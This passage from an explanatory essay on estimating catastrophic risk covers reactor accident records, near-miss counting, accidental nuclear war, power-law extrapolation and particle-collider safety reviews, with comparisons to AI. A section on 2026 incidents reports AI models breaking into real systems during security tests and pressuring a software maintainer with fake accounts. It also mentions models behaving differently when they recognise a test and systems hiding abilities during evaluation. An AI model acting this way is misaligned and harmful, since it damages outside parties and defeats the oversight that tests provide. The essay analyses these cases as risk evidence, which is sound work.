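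How far off the 1975 estimate was depends on the reference class. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) gives the American record. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts three significant accidents worldwide, and Raju counts every commercial reactor that suffered a significant melting of fuel.

| Record | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
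|---|---|---|---|
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |
| World, significant accidents only | 3 | over 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| World, every commercial reactor with a significant melt | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |

All three rates are about three to ten times as high as one in 20,000. Bad luck could explain the first two. If the 1975 estimate were exactly right, there would be a 17% chance of at least one accident in the American record and an 8% chance of three or more in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of eight accidents in Raju's record would be less than one in 500,000.

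That last figure overstates the case against Rasmussen's team because it is calculated as if the three meltdowns at Fukushima were independent, when one tsunami caused all of them. Raju's count also includes designs the team never examined, such as Chernobyl's. Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, object to any such pooling because reactors differ from one another and engineers have changed them after each accident. The 1975 estimate was probably several times too low for the reactors of its day, a smaller error than its critics sometimes suggest.

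Manufacturers have since published much lower estimates of accident rates for new designs, some below one in a million. Raju shows that rates this low cannot be right for the reactors that have operated so far, and argues that steady improvements in safety would not explain the difference. The operating record is weaker evidence about any single new design.

Fukushima shows how a common cause can invalidate this kind of calculation. The tsunami disabled twelve of the complex's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and floods but, as Siu and colleagues point out, gave no figure for how much these hazards added to the chance of a core melt.

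Analysts have added many missing causes since then, often after an accident drew attention to them. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, for example, led to detailed models of fires. Improving a model this way depends on surviving the accidents that reveal its gaps, so it helps much less with a disaster that might happen only once.

### Counting near misses

Precursors provide more evidence than disasters because there are more of them. The outside reviewers of the 1975 study recommended analysing them, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explain the method, which has five main steps.

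1. Collect reports. The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions and other serious departures from normal operation. Inspectors work permanently at every site, so a plant would find it hard to hide one.

2. Discard the minor events. Reviewers currently drop about 85% of reports at this stage.

3. Place each remaining event on an event tree. Everything that actually went wrong counts as certain. The safeguards that worked, or that nobody needed, keep their usual probabilities of failure, and analysts allow for the chance that operators fix the problem in time.

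4. Multiply the remaining probabilities along each path to core damage and add up the paths. The result is the probability that this event would have ended in core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" one at one in a thousand.

5. Add up the figures for all the precursors in a period and divide by the number of reactor-years. The result is an estimate of the accident rate.

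In July 2024, for instance, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically, and emergency generators and backup water pumps started. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the chance that such an event would lead to core damage at four in a million. The event was one of ten precursors that year.

The programme's analysts first reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, which implied a rate of 0.0023 severe core-damage accidents per reactor-year, or about one every 430 reactor-years. That is 46 times the 1975 estimate. For 1980 and 1981, the rate fell to 0.00016, or about one every 6,000 reactor-years. Analysts attributed the drop to more reliable systems and new protective features. But the early event trees were crude, and Sattison warns against inferring long-term trends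 from reports whose methods changed.

The number of near misses can be a poor guide to the risk. From 2015 to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, and two of them, both cases where a plant lost its outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator who tracked only the count could underestimate the risk in a year with few incidents or overestimate it in a year with many.

The method's advantage is that analysts need to estimate only the steps that did not happen. But those estimates still depend on their model, and the method can't detect a kind of disaster that gives no warning.

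### False alarms and accidental nuclear war

Early-warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times. In 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, models how such an alarm could start a war. It combines the rate of false alarms with the probability that leaders would launch missiles in response, and allows for a possible crisis between the two countries. Barrett and Baum later drew the fault tree for runaway AI.

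As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, one alarm in ten is still unresolved when a leader has to decide whether to launch, and the leader then has a 5% chance of launching. Multiplying these gives a yearly probability of accidental war of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

Now suppose that the countries are in a crisis one-tenth of the time. In a crisis, 30% of alarms stay unresolved, and the leader has a 30% chance of launching in response to each of those, because an attack seems more plausible. The yearly probability rises to about one in 740, and two-thirds of it comes from crisis periods.

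The lack of launches so far is surprisingly weak evidence that a serious alarm is unlikely to cause one. Ten serious alarms without a launch would only put an upper bound of 26% on the chance of a launch per alarm. If most of those alarms came in calm periods, they would be even weaker evidence about what a leader would do in a crisis. The model also leaves out wars that leaders start deliberately, so its result is not the total risk of nuclear war.

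### The AI break-ins of 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

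In a separate test that July, a Claude model targeted a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. It described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted.

These incidents are candidate precursors for the loss-of-control route, and they can be compared with each step of the four-step chain.

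| Step | What the incidents showed | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|
| A highly capable system exists | Models could enter real organisations' systems | The ability to kill on a large scale or hold on to power |
| It pursues a harmful aim | Models acted against outsiders while carrying out an assigned task | A lasting aim of their own that conflicts with human interests |
| Safeguards fail | Isolation from the internet failed, and the models' training did not make them stop | Failure of every other safeguard, or successful resistance to being shut down |
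| Society does not recover | Nothing | Any damage that was hard to repair |

Given the incidents in the table, someone who thought that AI models would never attack real targets unless a person intended it should now consider that step more likely. But the incidents provide almost no information about the last step, and the safeguards missing from the UK test had been left out deliberately.

A calculation like the NRC's would also need the probability that such an incident becomes a catastrophe. With ten incidents a year, the yearly risk is one in 100,000 if each has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, and about 1% if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Nobody has a tested event tree with which to choose between those figures. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of the reactor method for AI in which assessors trace possible paths to harm, write down their assumptions,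 and assign each path a band of risk instead of a single probability.

Even the count of precursors is uncertain. Several incidents that share one configuration error are closer to a single precursor than to several independent ones. The number of tests without incidents also matters, since four incidents in a hundred tests would be more worrying than four in a million. A fall in the count might not mean that models had become safer. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often produced text describing the scenario as a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

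### From small disasters to large ones

Analysts can also use smaller disasters to estimate the frequency of larger ones. Many kinds of harm roughly follow a *power law*, in which the frequency of events of at least size x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α determines how quickly frequency falls as size increases. Events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare if α is 1, but only about three times as rare if α is 0.5.

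The exponent makes an enormous difference over a long extrapolation. An event that kills 820 million people, about a tenth of humanity, is 16.4 million times as large as one that kills 50. With an exponent of 1, it is also about 16 million times as rare, but with an exponent of 0.5, it is only about 4,000 times as rare. If AI caused one disaster a year with at least 50 deaths, the chance of one with at least 820 million deaths in the next 75 years would be about 1 in 220,000 with an exponent of 1 and nearly 2% with an exponent of 0.5.

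An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the answer about fivefold. Analysts estimate the exponent mainly from small disasters, because large ones are too rare to provide much data. Freitas-Groff extrapolated from recorded AI incidents to the death of eight billion people and got an average probability of about 0.07%, but called the method tenuous and the fit poor.

The exponent may also change with size. Rasmussen's team calculated the yearly probability, for each plant, of accidents with different numbers of deaths:

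| Deaths | Yearly probability per plant |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300, the largest accident considered | about 1 in 1 billion |

The exponent is about 0.5 between 10 and 100 deaths, 1 between 100 and 1,000, and nearly 2 above that. In the team's model, the amount of radioactive material in a reactor and the number of people living downwind set a practical limit on the worst accident. Extrapolating from only the first two rows to 3,300 deaths would give an estimate of about 1 in 60 million, some sixteen times the team's figure.

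A trend fitted to smaller accidents can underestimate the largest ones when those have a mechanism of their own. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* summarises a study of 174 nuclear accidents by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette. They found that the damage from a typical accident fell by more than two-thirds after Three Mile Island, but the worst accidents followed no clear pattern. They use the term "dragon-kings" for extreme events that do not belong to the same distribution as smaller ones.

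The risk from asteroids is much easier to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept extrapolation from small impacts to large ones because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy. A large asteroid does damage in much the same way as a small one, only with more energy.

Whether AI disasters are similar depends on how the largest ones would happen. Deaths from faulty medical advice or self-driving car crashes might follow a power law only up to some size, because doctors, regulators or customers would intervene before the toll grew larger. Extending that curve to 820 million deaths would overstate the risk. But the largest disasters might instead come from AI systems that take control and prevent anyone from intervening. A record of crashes and bad advice contains no examples of this, so the same extrapolation could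 greatly understate the risk.

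## What the particle-collider safety reviews show

In 1999 and again in 2008, some people feared that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. Physicists had no record of similar disasters, large or small, so they had to look for other evidence. Other scientists then published detailed criticisms of their findings. The exchange is the best-documented attempt to put a limit on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

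### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues gave strong physical reasons why this would not happen. They conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but gave no figure for the risk.

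In a 1959 magazine interview, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project, reportedly said he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the mathematical physicist Adrian Kent could find nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that could have produced this number. Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the original work, sent word to Kent in 2000 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

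The figure suggests that Compton would have accepted a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone during wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss is about 7,000 lives. Kent found no sign that the magazine's readers objected.

### The strangelet chain

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to collide gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. Shortly before it started up, people asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them in *Scientific American* but mentioned another speculative possibility, the strangelet. Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how Wilczek's reassurance seems to have set off fears about strangelets.

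A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Kent lists five conditions that must all hold for one to destroy the Earth:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with a negative electric charge can be stable.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. A strangelet produced this way survives the collisions that bring it to rest in the surrounding material.
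5. It then fuses with nuclei to make larger negative strangelets, in a runaway reaction that consumes the planet.

A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positively charged. A negative strangelet would attract them, while a positive one would repel them and stay harmlessly in the detector wall.

According to Kent, physicists generally find the arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but the last two would be plausible if the first three were true. Almost all the improbability therefore comes from the first three conditions. An analyst who gave all five a small probability and multiplied them would commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

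Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) concluded that theory alone was enough to exclude it. Some facts would make one step towards disaster likelier but another less likely, which is the reverse of a common cause. For example, stronger forces between quarks could give strange matter a negative charge, but they would also tend to make it fall apart.

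Strangelets would also be hard to make in a collider. They are cold by the standards of nuclear physics and the collisions are extremely hot, so the reviewers repeated a comparison between producing one and making an ice cube in a furnace. One model, which they considered likely to overestimate the danger, gave a probability of about 2 in 10³⁵ that RHIC would ever produce a typical dangerous strangelet.

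Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, thought nobody understood the forces between quarks well enough to say whether strangelets were stable, so they looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei. They have been colliding with other nuclei for billions of years, so if such collisions could start a runaway reaction, the results should be visible in the sky.

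The Moon provides useful evidence because it has no atmosphere to protect it and its surface contains iron. Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place there at energies relevant to the danger. RHIC was due to produce about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years. Since the Moon survived its collisions, the margin of safety seems enormous.

However, the argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so anything it produces flies onward fast and would probably break up before stopping. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end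 up inside newly forming stars. A star that contained one would turn into strange matter and probably explode like a supernova.

Let p be the probability that one collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun would have a probability of about 10¹⁶ × p of containing one. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years and would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by 50%, so p must be less than 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC produces 20 billion collisions a year, which puts the risk below 2 in a billion per year and below 2 in 100 million over ten years.

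Busza and colleagues derived their own bounds from the Moon's survival under four sets of assumptions. The last column below shows each bound multiplied by six billion, the number of people then alive.

| Evidence | Natural collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernovae | Heavy nuclei meeting head-on at RHIC's energy or above | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
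| Moon | Iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon | Very heavy nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon | Very heavy nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | None | No limit below six billion |

The reviewers preferred the strongest of the lunar bounds because theory suggests that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron is a fair substitute for gold. But they had used the Moon to avoid relying on theory. They admitted that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

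The supernova bound also depends on assumptions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for ways it could fail. If strangelets lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than about a million years, one made at RHIC would have time to come to rest and start growing, but one made in space would decay before it reached a star, so astronomers would see no resulting supernova. Kent also considered positively charged strangelets, which are supposedly harmless. A spacecraft built with reused detector parts might carry one into the Sun, where the pressure could force it together with nuclei.

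None of these possibilities makes the disaster likely. A bound is the largest risk that the evidence does not rule out, and the true risk can be far smaller. For RHIC, the true risk would be zero if the standard view of strange matter is correct. The theoretical estimate of 2 in 10³⁵ and the weakest numerical bound of 1 in 100,000 could therefore both be correct, even though they differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

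The lunar bounds are also less strict than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that they assume cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is not surprising. Applying the usual 95% standard, as in the rule of three, would make each bound about three times as high.

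### Are 120 expected deaths acceptable?

Dar and colleagues called their result, a chance of at most two in 100 million, "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent disagreed, because with six billion people at risk, that bound allows an expected loss of 120 lives. Most people accept a risk of two in 100 million to their own lives, but no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public through some ordinary radiation hazard. Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing that expected number for certain, because people and governments are normally averse to risk.

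The comparison with radiation safety is even less favourable. At the time, British rules for solid nuclear waste disposal required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million a year. Kent assumed a typical accident would kill about five people. Killing six billion is about a billion times worse, so the same standard would require a yearly extinction risk below about one in 10¹⁵. The bound from supernovae is two million times too weak to guarantee that. If future generations count too, Kent's rough calculation lowers the limit to one in 10²².

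Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A reasonable objection is that the calculation ignores benefits. Physics research might one day save many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed one in 10¹⁵. Kent partly accepted this but replied that the public would still refuse an experiment certain to kill 120 people, even if it had such benefits.

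Some officials preferred to compare the risk from RHIC with the risk from asteroids. The yearly risk of extinction from an impact is perhaps one in a billion, so they thought a smaller artificial risk might be tolerable. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

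There is a wider dispute about whether expected deaths are the right measure for such tiny probabilities. But the multiplication shows that the supernova bound alone was less reassuring than its authors suggested. It doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous, because 120 is the expected number of deaths only if the risk is as high as the bound allows.

Some of the original reassurances were wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk equaled their bound, running it that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a case with a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", even though a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

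After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed such phrases. In the revised paper, they said they did not attempt to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and they put more weight on the theoretical arguments. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the original version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

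RHIC has operated since 2000 without destroying anything, but that is almost no evidence against a risk as low as 1 in 100,000.

### Only survivors can look at the record

Another weakness of arguments from survival is that observers will always find their own planet intact, however often planets get destroyed.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this survivor bias with a simple model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all inhabited planets suffer a huge catastrophe, and that intelligent observers appear on only 1 in 100 of those but on all the others. Out of 20,000 planets, observers appear on the 10,000 that escape and on 100 of the 10,000 that are hit, so only about 1% of planets with observers have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who assumed their own planet's history was typical would think catastrophes about fifty times rarer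 than they are.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied this to colliders in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* and looked for evidence free of the bias. Other planets and old stars are useful because people could still be alive to notice if, for example, Mars had turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter.

Neither can help with vacuum decay, the third disaster people feared from RHIC. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might start a change that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Nobody could observe this happening elsewhere, because the light from it would not arrive before the change itself.

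For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They inferred that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, and concluded that the yearly risk from a collider is below one in a trillion.

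Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the version published in *Nature* contained a fundamental error. If planets are destroyed at a constant rate after they form, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the date the Earth formed gives no information about the rate. The inference works only for a disaster that can also ruin a region of space before any planet forms there. Vacuum decay could do this, but it is implausible that black holes or strangelets could. The extended version of the paper uses the argument from the Earth's age only for vacuum decay, and its acknowledgements list Kent among those who spotted loopholes in an earlier draft.

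Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000 used in the paper that corrected the RHIC argument for ignoring survivor bias. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports only a factor of 10, which would raise the bound to one in ten billion.

### Three arguments about black holes

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, reaches much higher energies than RHIC, so some of the earlier reassurances did not apply to it. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their margin of safety would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions of heavy nuclei. Their upper bound on the probability of catastrophe over ten years would then be about 1 in 1,000.

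By 2008, physicists had better evidence from an earlier collider, RHIC. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reported that simple models of heat and energy matched the particles produced at RHIC very well. This severely limited estimates of how many strangelets the LHC could make.

The argument that colliders posed no danger from black holes had to change more than once. In 1999, the Brookhaven reviewers calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was far too weak to make a black hole. New theories then suggested that space may have extra dimensions, in which case gravity would be much stronger at very short distances and colliders might make tiny black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that CERN's safety group answered in 2003 that these black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation.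 But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and a few physicists had questioned whether it always happens.

The argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore has three stages, each of which assumes that the one before has failed.

The first stage is evaporation. Several independent derivations support it, as does the basic principle of quantum physics that an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it. A black hole made from ordinary particles should be able to turn back into them, and should do so in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

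Even if the black holes do not evaporate, most would start with an electric charge, because quarks are charged. Cosmic rays would have been making the same objects for billions of years, and the charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Since both still exist, stable charged black holes must be harmless. The danger remains only if the black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate, which would be odd because the two processes rest on similar quantum principles. If those principles are wrong, the evaporation argument fails, but the cosmic-ray argument becomes stronger because the black holes are more likely to keep their charge.

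The third stage is about what would follow if this odd case were true. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, but a few of the slower ones made at the LHC might stay inside it, so the Earth's survival so far would not show that the LHC is safe. How fast they grew would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to grow dangerous. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago, because these stars are dense enough to stop them. Yet astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth would not be in danger whatever the distance is.

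Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside stars, so errors in those rates would probably make the danger look greater than it is. They concluded that there was no significant risk, but didn't estimate a probability.

Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, because the astrophysical evidence changes as the energy rises. They ruled out stable charged black holes and used white dwarfs and neutron stars to set limits on neutral ones.

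They also found that Giddings and Mangano had simplified one calculation in a way that undercounts the black holes trapped inside the Earth. For the new collider, the simplified calculation would count only about 50% to 70% of them. The mistake made little difference to the LHC's safety, which did not depend on the exact number trapped, but no one published a correction for eight years.

### When the argument is wrong

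Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of experience into a general point. When a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and it isn't, so the two probabilities add up to the total. Applying the chain rule to each gives:

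P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The same applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible, because the disaster could still happen if the report's argument is flawed.

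Error rates in other work give a rough sense of how often such arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. When hospital staff give a drug, they get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

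"Probing the Improbable" divides the failures of risk estimates into three kinds. A calculation can go wrong, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. A model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old.

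The supernova argument takes about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound. Even Kent's published critique doubled the weakest of the Brookhaven bounds by mistake, and Kent corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson queried the figures.

These error rates are only a rough guide to collider reviews, because most come from medicine and many errors, like Kent's, don't change the conclusion. The larger difficulty is that we can't use an error rate to estimate the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. That probability could be very low, since a mistake in the supernova calculation would not make strange matter stable. If the argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster then had a one-in-a-billion chance, the possibility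 of a flaw would add one in a trillion to the risk.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how likely disaster would be if a safety argument were flawed, but they argue that an experiment's defenders should have to justify a low estimate. For example, if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

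Ord and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. This is true in general, but when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another is that no argument is ever certain, so the problem always remains. They reply that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument is wrong.

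A third objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that nobody knows of any way that dropping one could cause such a disaster, so disaster is just as likely if the pencil stays on the desk, and the two possibilities cancel out.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take reported risks at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported risk.

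The possibility that an argument is flawed lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises very low ones. If an argument implies a 99.99% chance of disaster, but there is a 5% chance that it is flawed and the chance of disaster would then be 10%, the overall probability falls to about 95.5%. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 22. Estimates in the middle hardly change. With the same 5% chance of a flaw, an estimate of 10% would become 10.5% if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were 20%, and 9.75% if it were 5%.

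### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most reassuring evidence about colliders came from natural collisions, and there is no equivalent natural evidence for AI. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound explicitly excludes disasters that become possible only after people develop a certain technology. The closest natural comparison is probably the arrival of a more capable species, but Freitas-Groff's estimates from it vary too widely to offer the reassurance that the survival of the Moon and white dwarfs gave for colliders.

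No settled theory rules out an AI catastrophe, either. Physicists could say that the collider risk was zero if their understanding of strange matter was right, and decades of experiments supported parts of that understanding. No comparable theory predicts what aims a highly capable AI system will have after training, or what it will do if it can escape control. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion would need an argument at least as reliable as the physicists', and nobody has one. The lack of such a theory is an equal problem for anyone who is nearly certain of disaster.

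The steps in the AI chain depend on human choices, whereas the stability of strange matter is a fact of nature that no forecast or policy can change. Whether safeguards on an AI system fail depends partly on how much time and money its developers spend on them, so a frightening forecast that leads them to spend more makes failure less likely. A single laboratory could have removed the risk from RHIC by not turning it on. To remove the risk from AI in the same way, many companies and governments would have to hold back, including some that distrust each other.

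The estimates also differ in size. Kent and the Brookhaven reviewers were arguing about bounds of one in many thousands or billions. Hubinger's 10% is a direct estimate of the probability that AI kills everyone. With a little over eight billion people alive, it implies more than 800 million expected deaths. For anyone who accepts the 10%, disputes about tiny probabilities are irrelevant, because 10% is far above the acceptable limit whether that limit is one in a billion or one in 10¹⁵.

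The chance that an argument is wrong matters less for a 10% estimate but could still matter for low ones. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100 would rise to about 0.8% if their reasoning had a 10% chance of being badly flawed and the risk in that case were 5%. However, a good forecaster may already have allowed for being wrong, and adjusting the figure again would then count the same doubt twice. The collider bounds needed the adjustment because they came from a single line of calculation.

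The uneventful history of the colliders is little evidence about AI in either direction. Before physicists switched on the LHC, they had several strong reasons to rule out the disasters people feared. Nobody has yet produced equally strong reasons to rule out an AI catastrophe, so its probability remains uncertain, but this doesn't show that it is high.

### Methods that carry over

The way physicists built and tested their arguments is more useful than the numbers. Giddings and Mangano asked at each stage what would follow if the previous argument was wrong. An AI developer could do the same by arguing that a system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that it could not get past its safeguards even if it had the ability, and that people could shut it down even if it got past them. But these arguments, like safeguards, could share a weakness. A system that could hide its abilities during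 tests might defeat the first argument and weaken the other two.

Evidence from a less powerful machine can also help, as RHIC's data did for the LHC. Kent had suggested that Brookhaven run cautious preliminary experiments to check its theories before using the collider fully. AI developers can study weaker systems before building stronger ones, but this will help only if the stronger systems behave similarly.

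Kent recommends *red teams*, groups whose job is to find flaws in the case for safety while another team defends it, and so do Ord and colleagues. At Brookhaven and CERN, many of the people who judged the danger worked in the same field as the physicists who wanted the experiments. Wilczek reviewed a scenario that he had helped to publicise, and Mangano co-wrote both the main black hole study and the LHC safety review that appeared the same month. These overlaps don't make their physics wrong, but Kent, who was outside the review, was the one who pointed out what a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean for six billion people.

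Kent also proposed that society agree on an acceptable limit on risk well before anyone wants to run a particular experiment, after a debate that includes people with no stake in it. Brookhaven's reviewers had no such limit. They first described 1 in 10,000 as comfortable, and when Kent objected, they declined to say what figure would be comfortable. An AI company that waits for its test results before deciding how much risk is acceptable is similarly free to adjust its limit to fit them.

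## Why detailed and frightening scenarios distort estimates

Many people form their first estimate of the danger from AI from a story in which a catastrophe unfolds step by step. Experiments since the 1970s have found that describing an event differently can raise or lower people's estimates of its probability, even when the description adds no evidence.

### The conjunction fallacy

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. Everyone chose from nine categories, from less than 0.01% to 50%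 or more.

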